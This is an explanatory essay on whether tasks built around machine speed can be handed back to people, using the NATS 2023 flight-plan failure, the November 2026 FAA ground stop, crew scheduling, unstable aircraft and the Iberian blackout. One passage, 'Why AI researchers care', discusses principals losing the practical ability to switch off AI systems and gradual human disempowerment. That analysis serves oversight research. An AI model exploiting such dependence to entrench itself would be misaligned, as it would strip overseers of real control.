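# When Processes Built Around Machine Speed Can No Longer Be Run by Humans

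## What reverting to human operation requires

Reversion is the return of a task from machines to people, for hours or permanently, while the surrounding system keeps working. Airlines, hospitals, banks and electricity companies plan for it because they still need to serve customers when their software fails. Some of these plans work, but others are no longer possible because the organisation, after automating, rebuilt everything else around the machine's speed.

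In a hypothetical example, twelve clerks at a manufacturing company check and release 600 supplier payments a day, 50 each. The company buys software that does the day's work in a few minutes, and the clerks move to other jobs on the same floor. A year later the software fails for two days. The clerks return to their old desks, pay the urgent invoices first, phone the bank when necessary, and run about a day behind until the software is working again. Hardly any suppliers notice, because they have 30-day terms.

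Five years later, the company uses the software to pay thousands of small suppliers on delivery, making 40,000 payments a day. The suppliers have got used to being paid quickly, keep little cash, and unload a lorry only once the payment has arrived. The bank has closed its telephone desk and takes only digitally signed files. Most of the clerks have retired, and the company has rented out the floor where they sat. Then the same software fails again, and before lunch lorries are turning back at the gate without unloading. Even if all twelve clerks came back, they would need 67 working days to release one day's payments.

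The first failure slowed the system and the second broke it, although the software had not changed in between. A system slows rather than breaks if the people who depend on it still get what they need within the time they can wait. British financial regulators require a firm to name its important services and set for each an "impact tolerance", the most disruption it can tolerate (Shelby, 2026, *The AI Resilience Gap*).

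In its first year the payment company still had a manual fallback, meaning the people, tools, premises and procedures that an operator keeps ready to do the task by hand. The 30-day terms were a buffer, which is spare stock, time or capacity that absorbs a disruption before it causes harm. Co-adaptation wore both away. In this process, an operator and its suppliers, customers, rivals and regulators all make changes in response to automation, and each change makes the others harder to undo. Once the suppliers were holding little cash, the company could not easily go back to 30-day terms, and once the bank had closed its telephone desk, there was little point in keeping clerks who knew how to use it. Each decision was reasonable at the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, raises the possibility that a whole society could drift in the same way, with each act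 of delegation looking sensible and going back eventually becoming impossible in practice.

### Substituting, working by hand and stopping

When a machine fails or its operator decides to withdraw it, the operator can switch to another machine, do the work by hand, or stop the activity. Shelby sorts a firm's dependencies on AI in nearly the same way. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and time. It is "degradable" if the service could fall back, within its impact tolerance, on a reduced path such as a manual process or a fixed set of rules. It is "irreducible" if no fallback exists, so losing the AI component stops the service.

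Substituting another machine is the least painful choice where it is available, because it keeps the machine's speed and leaves the redesigned surroundings alone. But it returns none of the work to people, and it fails if the replacement shares the original's fault. Shelby worries that many firms build on models from the same few suppliers, so one supplier's failure could reach all of them at once, and no firm can see the shared exposure from its own records. The substitute can also be an older, simpler machine. In one of Shelby's worked examples, a firm replaces a rules engine that monitors payments with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the rules engine and kept no other path, it has nothing to go back to.

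Two failures in American aviation, nine days apart in November 2026, show the difference between working by hand and halting. On 22 November, during Thanksgiving travel, Delta Air Lines lost the software that checks the weight and balance of its aircraft before departure, and staff did the calculations by hand. AviationPros' *Delta System Outage Disrupts Flights Ahead of Thanksgiving Travel* reports that about 2,000 flights, 58% of Delta's total, had run late by that evening. Delta attributed roughly 70% of its delays and cancellations to the fault. The Straits Times' *Automation system problem at Delta causes flight delays* puts cancellations at only 3% of Delta's flights, so the airline slowed but did not halt. It was helped by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control and, at Delta's request, held back flights bound for Atlanta for part of the morning.

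On 13 November the FAA itself chose to stop departures at every airport in the country for more than four hours. The Transportation Secretary told reporters that routers in the agency's network had become overloaded and begun to send inconsistent information (Chicago Crusader, *Flights resume after four-hour nationwide shutdown*, 2026). Sources told CBS News that the outage began with a network update that set off a reboot and a crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). By 8:45 that evening airlines had cancelled over 6,000 departures. The schedule did not recover when the FAA lifted the stop, because aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities and federal limits on working hours kept many crews from flying late into the night to catch up.

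The FAA could halt departures because an aircraft at the gate can wait, but many activities have no safe state in which to pause. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents, proposes that equipment operated by an agent have a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop. This would help a lot with a robot arm but very little in a hospital, where patients still need care while the computers are off. The paper also proposes separate rules for each sector because interruption does more harm in some than in others.

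Hospitals tend to do urgent work by hand and halt some of the work that can wait. When computers at more than 12 hospitals of the Mass General Brigham group in Boston went down for most of a day, staff continued patient care using paper forms, but some elective outpatient procedures did not go ahead, WHDH reported in *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026).

### The conditions for working by hand

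Returning a task to people succeeds only if all of the following hold.

1. People can react fast enough. A clerk has hours to release a payment, while the flight computer of an unstable fighter aircraft corrects it many times a second.
2. They can handle the volume.
3. They can read the state of the system: what is finished, what is pending, and whether the figures in front of them are right.
4. Reserves last until the switch to manual work is complete.
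5. Staff who know the work still exist, and so do premises where they can do it.
6. Counterparties accept manual dealings. A counterparty is the other side of a transaction or data exchange, such as a bank, a supplier or a court.
7. Rivals do not exploit the slowness.
8. The law permits it.

An operator that fails any one condition cannot revert to human operation, even if it meets all the others. The payment company would need 800 clerks to handle 40,000 payments a day. With them, it still could not release any payments, because the bank accepts only signed files.

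The conditions affect one another. A large reserve gives an operator time to hire people, train them or get a rule waived, so it can make up for a shortage of staff, but it cannot make anyone's reflexes quicker. Volume is the easiest condition to meet partially, because an operator can do the urgent work and drop the rest. The hospitals in Boston could do this, and so to some extent could British air traffic control when its flight-plan software stopped in August 2023.

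Of the eight conditions, reading the state of the system seems to have been the decisive one for the FAA. Its network was sending unreliable information, and more controllers would not have helped. Electricity companies have gone furthest in documenting what this condition requires. Their control rooms monitor and operate distant equipment through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software. FERC and NERC (2017), the federal regulator and the reliability body for the American grid, jointly studied how utilities would restore power after a blackout if they had lost SCADA. The North American Transmission Forum (NATF), an association of grid operators, listed 11 capabilities that a control room needs in the same situation and ranked them through a limited industry survey.

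NATF ranked external voice links first and internal ones second, followed by a calculation of how far a region's power flows have strayed from schedule, and then live readings of the grid's frequency. The "Human Remote Terminal Unit" was seventh. This means sending out staff with telephones to do the job of a remote terminal unit, the device at a substation that reports measurements and carries out commands. Some other entries are computer functions, such as the automatic control of generators and the real-time analysis of what would happen if a line failed. What NATF calls the grid's "spare tire" is therefore a mixture of simpler automation and people who read dials and talk to each other.

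With AI, the same condition has a further difficulty, because the firm may not know that the machine has failed. Shelby gives the example of a model that scores credit applications while the firm gradually moves into a new group of customers. The model answers every application on time and every monitor shows a healthy service, but the scores get steadily worse, and the firm doesn't revert to human operation because nobody has noticed the failure. Shelby recommends monitoring the accuracy of the outputs as well as the uptime, and deciding in advance how wrong the model may be before the firm treats it as down.

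Of the conditions for reverting, adequate staffing is the one operators can most easily believe they meet when they do not. In Shelby's view, a fallback that a firm has documented but not resourced is not a control, and it is "fictional" if the firm has scrapped the manual process or let it wither. In another of the worked examples, a financial firm puts a chatbot in front of its customers but can revert because it keeps a contact centre large enough to take over every query. The danger is that the firm gradually cuts the centre to save money until it can no longer handle the load, while the risk register still lists it as the fallback. The only reliable test is to switch the chatbot off deliberately and see whether the centre can handle the queries.

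Removing the machine does not bring the skill back. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, uses the term "capability debris" for the judgement and expertise that an organisation loses when it adopts AI, and notes that organisations often expect these to return by themselves once the system is gone. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a society that delegates to AI, in which the speed at which people relearn a skill is multiplied by the skill they still have. Skill near zero therefore recovers at a rate near zero, and a decade of delegation takes centuries of practice to undo. That figure follows from the model's assumptions and is not based on observation. A real company can recover faster by hiring from a competitor that still does the work by hand. It cannot do so once every competitor has automated too, so skill lost across a whole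 industry is a much worse problem than skill lost in one firm.

Reverting to human operation can depend on conditions the operator does not control. During the Boston outage, a patient who had come through surgery could not move to a recovery centre because staff could not complete the electronic transfer documents, even though the hospital had paper and people willing to use it. The speed of competitors is another such condition. While a shop that adds up bills by hand for a day loses a few customers, a trading firm that prices by hand against machines could lose money on every deal, because the machines will have acted on the news before its traders finish reading it.

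Laws can get in the way of reverting to human operation even when they weren't written with automation in mind, as the limits on flight crews' hours did on 13 November. The law also doesn't always require companies to keep a fallback. *The Law of Stop* points out that under the EU's AI Act, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may" include backup plans.

### Why AI researchers care

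Most people who plan for reversion are preparing for a machine that fails and has to be restored. Researchers in AI safety also consider the case where the machine works well and people want to turn it off. An AI system's principal, the person or body it acts for, may keep the right to switch it off but lose the practical ability to do so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes an organisation that retains legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. It could still switch the system off, but it could not cope with the consequences. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since independent fallbacks, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions all make those consequences easier to manage. On the scale of a society, the same loss of practical ability is relevant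 to the hypothesis that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out, in which people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover.

Most known cases of failed or difficult reversion involve conventional software, not AI in the modern sense. When the FAA grounded the country's flights, some speculated that the cause was SMART, an AI-assisted tool the agency had recently begun to introduce. Its maker denied any connection, as Texas Public Radio reported in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026), and officials blamed old network equipment. The lack of AI cases matters little for most of the eight conditions. A bank that doesn't accept paper will refuse it whether the software that failed was a neural network or a spreadsheet. The evidence is thinner on the points where AI may be worse than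 older automation: errors that nobody notices and suppliers that a whole industry shares. On those points, Shelby's cases are only illustrations, and the recorded outages are a poor guide because everyone could see that the system was down.

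## When manual capacity falls below demand

Volume is the only condition for returning to manual work that an operator can check on paper. If work arrives at rate A and people can do it by hand at rate M, the outcome depends on whether M is larger than A, and by how much.

### The arithmetic of a queue

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard simple case. Items arrive at random moments, one server deals with them in order, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average. While M exceeds A, the mean time an item spends in the system, counting both the wait and the handling, is

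$$W = \frac{1}{M-A}$$

Multiplying the average time an item spends in the system (W) by the number of items arriving per hour (A) gives the average number of items in the system. This formula applies only when the number of items staff can process per hour (M) exceeds A, because otherwise the queue never settles. When M is below A, the backlog grows by A − M items every hour until A or M changes.

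The table takes A as 800 flight plans an hour, which is a busy hour in British air traffic control.

| Manual capacity M (plans an hour) | Mean time in the system | Plans in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 4.5 seconds | 1 on average |
| 850 | 1.2 minutes | 16 on average |
| 810 | 6 minutes | 80 on average |
| 801 | 1 hour | 800 on average |
| 800 | no steady state | no upper limit |
| 640 | no steady state | 160 more every hour |
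| 60 | no steady state | 740 more every hour |

Cutting manual capacity from 850 to 810 plans an hour removes less than 5% of it but makes the wait five times as long. If capacity falls by another 11 plans an hour, there is no steady state. This is the throughput cliff, the point where manual capacity falls below demand and the backlog grows until the operator turns demand away. A manager who cuts manual capacity a little each year will see nothing alarming until it is very close to demand.

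A short drill can also underestimate the queue, because when capacity is only slightly above demand, the queue takes a long time to reach its average length. The usual measure of this settling time is 1/(√M − √A)², which is about 80 minutes at a capacity of 850 but 32 hours at 810. An operator that tested its fallback at 810 for one afternoon would see a much shorter queue than it would get in a week of real use.

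When capacity exceeds demand, all the waiting comes from irregular timing, since 801 perfectly regular slots an hour could absorb 800 perfectly regular plans with no queue. Once capacity falls below demand, irregularity hardly matters, and the backlog grows at about the rate of demand minus capacity. The same subtraction shows how fast a shop's shelves empty when deliveries stop, and how fast AI-written code accumulates awaiting human review.

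### The British flight-plan failure of August 2023

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans failed at NATS, the company that runs most British air traffic control. The fullest account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), by a panel of four appointed by the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority.

A flight from Los Angeles to Paris that would cross British airspace triggered the failure. The airline's flight plan was valid. Eurocontrol, which collects and distributes flight plans for Europe, added its usual extra waypoints (named points along the route). The British software then searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. The first two candidates appeared only among Eurocontrol's additions, so the software tried Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. It found DVL in the airline's original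 plan, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The aircraft therefore appeared to leave British airspace long before entering it, and the software shut itself down to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers.

The backup took over, received the same plan and shut down too. All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own hardware and power supply in case a machine broke, but it ran the same program. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate codes, but the manufacturer missed that logic in the coding. It was an ordinary programming error in conventional software, with no AI involved, and over 15 million plans had gone through before one exposed it.

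From 08:32, staff had to type in flight plans by hand. The Swanwick control centre had only seven terminals for this, because staff normally use them just to correct the few plans that the software rejects. The panel put the manual rate at about 60 plans an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour and about 900 at peak. With all seven terminals in use, each would process one plan every seven minutes, so handling 800 an hour would take more than 90 terminals. The Prestwick control centre also had terminals, but its staff had not been trained to enter a full plan.

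The system that supplies NATS controllers with flight data stores the next four hours of it as a buffer, so nothing changed on their screens at first. But controllers base their decisions on this data, and it goes out of date as aircraft change speed, height and route. Staff therefore spent most of their typing capacity updating flights already in the air rather than entering new ones. NATS told the panel that after about two hours there are too many changes for people to keep up with, however many hours of data are stored. Disruption also adds to the typing, because airlines file new routes and times to get round it. So this kind of failure both lowers M and raises A.

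Events that day closely matched that estimate. NATS contacted Eurocontrol at 10:43, and restrictions limiting flights to 360 an hour across all British airspace began at 11:00, almost two and a half hours after the failure. The limit fell to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. Because the restrictions rationed take-off slots, they could not affect aircraft already flying or departures from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. NATS began to ease them at 15:24, after the repair, and had lifted them all by 18:03.

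If NATS had restricted nothing and every plan had stayed in line, the backlog would have grown by 740 an hour, reaching 2,960 after four hours. Typing those in at 60 an hour would take 49 hours, even if no new plans arrived in the meantime. With the software running again at a rate C, the time needed to clear the backlog from a failure of T hours is

$$\frac{(A-M)\,T}{C-A}$$

If C is 900, the software would have spare capacity of 100 plans an hour and would need nearly 30 hours to catch up, or 7.4 hours for each hour of failure. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since 900 is the software's peak traffic and its limit may be higher.

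The formula fits the airlines better. On one of the busiest days of the year they had few empty seats and few idle crews, so their C was barely above their A. The last re-routed passengers completed their journeys the following weekend, although flight-plan processing had returned to normal on Monday evening.

NATS and Eurocontrol turned demand away, so no backlog of thousands of plans built up. A week later, NATS (2023) estimated that airlines had cancelled more than 1,500 flights on the day and that about 5,500 had flown, some 575 of them late because of the incident. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, and the regulator estimated that more than 700,000 people were affected.

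Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result of the failure. Controllers had accurate data throughout, which the panel called a significant achievement by the staff. The fallback protected safety but not throughput, which nobody had required it to protect. When the regulator chooses which new air traffic systems to audit, it considers whether the contingency mode is safe, but not normally how much traffic that mode can carry. A fallback's capacity can therefore shrink for years without anyone breaking a rule. The panel recommended that the regulator consider capacity as well.

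### What a real manual fallback would have cost

The panel pressed NATS on whether it could do more by hand. NATS replied that it would need about 200 extra staff, on a round-the-clock roster for the seven busiest months of the year, to match 80% of the software's capacity. This would cost £10.75 million a year. NATS also expected that so much manual typing would raise the error rate and create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel accepted that a manual fallback on that scale was not justified on safety or cost grounds, and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

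On cost alone, hiring the extra staff is a closer decision than it seems. The 2023 failure cost as much as seven to nine years of the extra staff, and the previous major NATS outage was in December 2014, less than nine years earlier. But the staff would have prevented only part of the damage, and only in a failure of this software. If 80% of capacity means 640 plans an hour, manual capacity would still have been below demand at busy times, and NATS would have had to restrict flights, though far fewer of them.

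The safety argument seems stronger to me than the cost argument, because a mistyped plan reaches a controller who relies on it, while a flight held at the gate is only delayed.

 

Ending the failure sooner would also have helped more than adding typists. Ending it an hour earlier would have saved 740 plans. To save that many by hand over four hours, staff would have had to type 245 an hour instead of 60. Much of the delay was avoidable. The faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue, so the software shut down again every time engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. Nobody called the manufacturer for more than four hours, and once called, its engineers found the answer within about 30 minutes.

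NATS estimated that keeping an engineer of that grade on site at all times would require 102 more staff and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel doubted that this was worthwhile year-round but saw a case for it in the busy summer months. It was more willing to support spending on faster repairs than on more fallback capacity.

### The American ground stop of November 2026

NATS lost its supply of new flight plans but kept its radar and radios. In the American ground stop of 13 November 2026, the network fault disrupted radar feeds and radio links. A four-hour buffer like the British one could not have covered the gap, because an aircraft's current position cannot be stored in advance. The FAA halted departures "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Nationwide Ground Stop*.

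The network failure began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and affected 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Older equipment was receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and that controllers and pilots used them to land the nearly 3,500 aircraft in the air. Critical military, police and emergency flights continued. Other aircraft on the ground waited until 8:15 p.m.

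The halt cut A to almost nothing at once, so the remaining capacity was enough for the aircraft already flying. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, not all of them due to the stop. The total passed 18,000 over three days, and the disruption affected more than 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*. The British limit of 30 flights an hour was also close to a halt, but NATS reached it in steps over two hours while choosing priority flights to exempt.

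The latest official account of the cause is the 1 December testimony of the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, who told a House subcommittee about the findings of a preliminary analysis. On 21 October a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, tried and failed to install a new device at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. He had trouble again on 13 November, because the main fibre-optic line had a fault he did not know about. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes Bedford as saying the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a cascade on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with signals.

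L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which it says worsened when one circuit was recently switched from copper to fibre. It has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. On 2 December the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that L3Harris had monitored the network inadequately and had refused to hand over its logs. His department has asked its inspector general to investigate, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). The FAA has not been able to interview the technician, so the dispute over blame may take a while to settle.

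Both sides agree that the fault lay in network equipment, which counts against early speculation that SMART, the FAA's AI tool, was to blame. The FAA had extended SMART to all 22 centres on 10 November, three days before the stop, but says the tool was not the cause, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*. The FAA and the tool's maker had an obvious interest in saying so, but L3Harris would have gained from blaming SMART and instead blamed its own network's routers.

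The tool's role also makes it an unlikely cause. Ortutay and Funk (2026) explain in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* that a team near Washington uses it to analyse schedules, weather and other data. The team sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on for controllers to consider. Controllers still direct the aircraft, so for now the FAA could switch SMART off without losing capacity.

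### When the backlog itself slows the work

Some manual tasks get harder as the backlog grows, because the items in it depend on each other. Typing in a flight plan takes about as long with a thousand plans waiting as with ten, but reassigning an airline's crews to its aircraft after a disruption gets harder with more flights. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten captains with ten flights, and about 2.4 quintillion ways to match twenty with twenty. Most of these combinations won't work, because a captain is in the wrong city or has run out of legal working hours. A scheduler needs only one that works, but each assignment leaves fewer captains for the remaining flights, and a new cancellation can undo an hour of matching.

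Southwest Airlines got into this position in December 2022, when a winter storm hit the United States just before Christmas. Cancellations came faster than its crew-scheduling software, a conventional optimisation program, could process them, and schedulers had to match crews with flights by hand. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told employees that the schedulers would get close to a full solution, and then another disruption would undo it. Southwest cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in the last eleven days of the month, stranding more than two million passengers. Its competitors, hit by the same storm, recovered days earlier.

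A backlog can keep growing after the storm that caused it has passed. In an invented example, suppose a crew-scheduling desk can make 50 changes an hour with no backlog, and one fewer for every ten changes outstanding. With a backlog of B, its hourly capacity is M = 50 − B/10. During the storm, 40 new changes arrive each hour, so a backlog below 100 shrinks and one above 100 grows. After the storm, only 20 arrive each hour, which raises that threshold to 300. But if the backlog has already reached 400, the desk can make only ten changes an hour, and the backlog keeps growing.

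Extra schedulers help less with matching crews to flights than with flight plans, because they draw on the same crews and can undo each other's matches. Cutting demand is a surer way to recover. Southwest flew only about a third of its schedule for several days, which gave it time to get crews and aircraft back into position, and then restarted close to normal.

Spare crews and aircraft can also work. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel found that how quickly each airline recovered after the British failure depended largely on whether it had uncommitted aircraft and crew. An operator cannot measure its manual rate for a task like this in a drill on a quiet day. The desk in the example would handle nearly 50 changes an hour in such a drill, five times what it can manage with 400 outstanding.

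## Control loops faster than human reaction

A control loop is a repeating cycle of measuring a system, computing a correction and applying it, as a driver does to keep a car in its lane. Whether a person can run a given loop depends on how fast errors grow before a correction takes effect. When they grow too fast for human reaction, the measures that can relieve an overwhelmed desk, such as cutting demand or adding staff, don't help because they don't make anyone react faster.

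### The delay limit

A hanging pendulum returns to rest after a push, but a broomstick balanced on a palm falls further from upright until somebody corrects it. The simplest equation for an unstable system like the broomstick is

$$x'(t) = a\,x(t) + u(t)$$

Here x is the error (the distance from where the system should be), u is the correction, and a is the rate at which the error grows. With no correction, the error doubles every 0.69/a seconds. A simple controller pushes back in proportion to the error. But measuring, deciding and acting take time, so it responds to the error as it was d seconds ago:

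$$u(t) = -k\,x(t-d)$$

With no delay, any gain k above a brings the error back to zero. With a delay, the controller goes on pushing after the error has gone, and if the gain is too high, each overshoot is bigger than the last. On the boundary between settling and diverging, the error swings back and forth at a constant size. Putting a steady swing of frequency ω into the equations gives a = k cos(ωd) and ω = k sin(ωd). Dividing the second by the first and rearranging gives

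$$a\,d = \frac{\omega d}{\tan(\omega d)}$$

The tangent of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees is larger than the angle in radians, so a·d is below 1 everywhere on the boundary. It follows that no gain stabilises the system once the delay d reaches 1/a, as Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025) prove in *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay*. Since the doubling time is 0.69/a, the correction has to arrive within about 1.44 doubling times.

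Operating close to that limit is impractical, because the range of gains that work shrinks as the delay grows.

| Delay × growth rate (a·d) | Gains that work, as multiples of a |
|---|---|
| 0 | anything above 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 to 15 |
| 0.5 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 1.17 |
| 1 | none |

At 0.9 a designer would need to know the growth rate to within a few per cent, and an aircraft's growth rate changes by far more than that as it speeds up or burns fuel. Real controllers can also apply only a limited correction. If the largest is U, an error bigger than U/a will keep growing whatever the controller does.

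The limit applies to controllers that react only to the old error. Kunisch and Rodrigues avoid it with a controller that predicts where the system will be when the correction arrives. People predict too, which partly explains why a practised juggler can do better than raw reaction time suggests. But any mistake in the prediction grows during the delay by a factor of e^(ad), which is 2.7 when a·d is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 10. Prediction therefore helps only people who are slightly too slow.

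In simple laboratory tests, people take about a quarter of a second to press a button after a light comes on. By the formula, they could only control systems whose errors take at least 0.17 seconds to double. The practical limit is much stricter. In a lecture on the dangers of unstable systems, Stein (2003) said a human operator's useful range extends to about two cycles a second, or roughly 12.6 radians a second. His rule of thumb for aircraft is that this range, the "available bandwidth", should be at least ten times the growth rate. Applied to a person, the rule means errors must take at least half a second to double.

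Stein's rule follows from a theorem by Hendrik Bode. Feedback can suppress disturbances at some frequencies only by amplifying them at others, and an unstable system has to amplify more than it suppresses. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. If the controller spreads the amplification evenly over its bandwidth Ω, disturbances grow by a factor of

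$$e^{\pi a/\Omega}$$

The amplification factor is about 1.4 when the bandwidth is ten times the growth rate. When the bandwidth is only twice the growth rate, the factor is 4.8, and small imperfections are enough to make the loop diverge. Short sticks are harder to balance than long ones because a stick's growth rate is √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity and L is the stick's length. Stein finds that the amplification rises steeply for sticks shorter than about a foot and a half.

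### Aircraft that fall out of the sky without a computer

An aircraft is unstable in pitch if its lift acts ahead of its centre of gravity. A slight rise of the nose then produces more lift, which raises the nose further. The Wright brothers' aeroplane was unstable in this way, but it diverged slowly enough for a pilot to control it by hand. According to Invention & Technology's *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, experience of flying it helped to settle whether stability was desirable. Designers avoided such instability for most of the twentieth century.

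A stable aircraft's tail has to push down to balance the lift, which adds drag, and the aircraft has to carry the tail's weight. An unstable aircraft has less of this drag and weight, and it responds faster to the controls. Designers could build unstable aircraft to get these benefits once they trusted computers to keep them level.

The X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was more unstable than most. Its designers wanted a slight instability at supersonic speed, but lift acts further forward below the speed of sound, which made the aircraft violently unstable there. Stein gives its growth rate as up to 6 per second, at which an error doubles in 0.12 seconds. By a simple formula, a pilot's delay would have to be below 0.17 seconds to control it. An aircraft's pitch follows a more complex equation that allows a somewhat longer delay, but Stein still doubts that a pilot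 could control the X-29 unaided for very long, comparing the task to balancing a one-foot stick.

The X-29's computers could only just keep the aircraft stable. They adjusted the control surfaces up to 40 times a second (NASA, 2021). Their sampling rate and the bending of the fuselage, which began at about seven cycles a second, limited the bandwidth to about 40 radians a second, less than seven times the growth rate of the instability. Several design teams looked for a controller that met the normal military safety margins, but none succeeded, so the authorities relaxed the requirement to let the X-29 fly.

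Because the pilot could not take over, the backups had to be machines. Stein puts the failure rate of even very good electronics at one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 per hour. The X-29 had three digital computers that voted, so the vote held unless two failed. If failures are independent, the chance of two in the same hour is between three in a million and three in a hundred million. Failures caused by a design error are not independent, because every copy has the error, as in the NATS failure. The X-29 therefore also carried three analog backups with simpler control laws and different hardware.

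The X-29 needs its software every fraction of a second, so if all its flight computers failed, the pilot could do nothing useful with the controls. Stein's summary for aircraft of this kind is "you eject or you die". He contrasts this with the Airbus A320, which also sends the pilot's commands through computers but is stable without them. If the A320's electronic connections fail in cruise, the crew can keep flying and land with a weak mechanical trim system, although a complete failure just before an automatic touchdown could be catastrophic.

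The U/a limit can cause a crash even when the computers are working. A prototype of the Saab Gripen, a fighter about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989, and the pilot survived with minor injuries. According to the reports Stein had when he gave the lecture that year, the hardware had not malfunctioned. The control surfaces could move only so fast, and the control software became unstable when it commanded them to move faster.

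### Grid frequency

Electricity grids also have control loops that are too fast for people, although their errors usually grow at a steady rate instead of doubling. The generators in a power station spin in step with the grid's frequency, which is 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators cannot instantly produce more power, so the missing energy comes from their rotation, which slows down.

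Inertia measures how much energy there is to draw on. The inertia constant H is the energy stored in the rotating machines at normal speed, divided by their rated power S, so it comes out in seconds. Rotational energy rises with the square of the speed, so at frequency f the stored energy is

$$E = H S \left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^2$$

where f₀ is the normal frequency. Suppose the grid loses a share ΔP of its power. The stored energy then falls by ΔP·S every second, and differentiating E near f₀ gives the rate at which the frequency drops:

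$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}$$

After a 5% loss on a 50 Hz grid with H = 6 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.21 Hz a second and takes 4.8 seconds to drop by 1 Hz. With H = 2 seconds, it falls by 0.63 Hz a second and takes 1.6 seconds. Low values of H are becoming more common because solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics, which add no inertia unless somebody designs them to imitate it.

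If the frequency drops by 1 Hz, to 49 Hz, grids in continental Europe start to disconnect customers automatically to bring demand back into line with supply. Inertia slows the drop, but the grid can use only about 4% of the energy stored in its spinning machines before the frequency gets that low. Long before then, automatic governors at the power stations should have opened the valves to add power, and batteries can respond faster still. Human dispatchers work over minutes, starting up other plants and rearranging flows so that the automatic reserves are free again for the next failure.

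Restoring the old level of inertia would not let dispatchers do this job. If they needed five minutes to replace the lost 5%, H would have to be 375 seconds to keep the frequency above 49 Hz, more than 60 times the higher figure above. Low inertia does make the automatic response harder, because it leaves a third of the time to act.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. The key failure was in controlling voltage. Some commentators blamed low inertia, but the official investigation rejected this, finding that the two countries would have lost step with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values" (quoted in the UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, 2026).

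Voltage rises when transmission lines carry little power, as on a sunny day when rooftop panels meet much of the local demand. Operators hold it down by using generators or large coils called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. In Spain, people connected and disconnected the reactors manually.

That morning the grid had oscillations, which are swings in power and voltage. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that the operators' standard measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage. Power Magazine reports that the operators had also disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage low. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) identifies this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability as the direct cause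 of the blackout.

Until 12:32, operators helped steady the voltage by connecting reactors by hand. The voltage then began to rise quickly, with about 58% of the reactor capacity in use. At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Nineteen seconds later, generators producing 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, followed one second later by another 928 megawatts across five provinces. Protective equipment disconnects generators when the voltage is too high, but disconnected generators stop absorbing reactive power, which raises the voltage for the rest. Unlike the fall in frequency, this kind of error makes itself larger, as in the unstable equation. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

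The remaining reactors were available throughout, but ENTSO-E found that operators could not connect them in time because manual switching was too slow. According to pv magazine, operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying.

The automatic defences disconnected customers to stop the frequency from falling, but this could not stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had already reported that the defences worked as planned but could not contain an incident of this kind.

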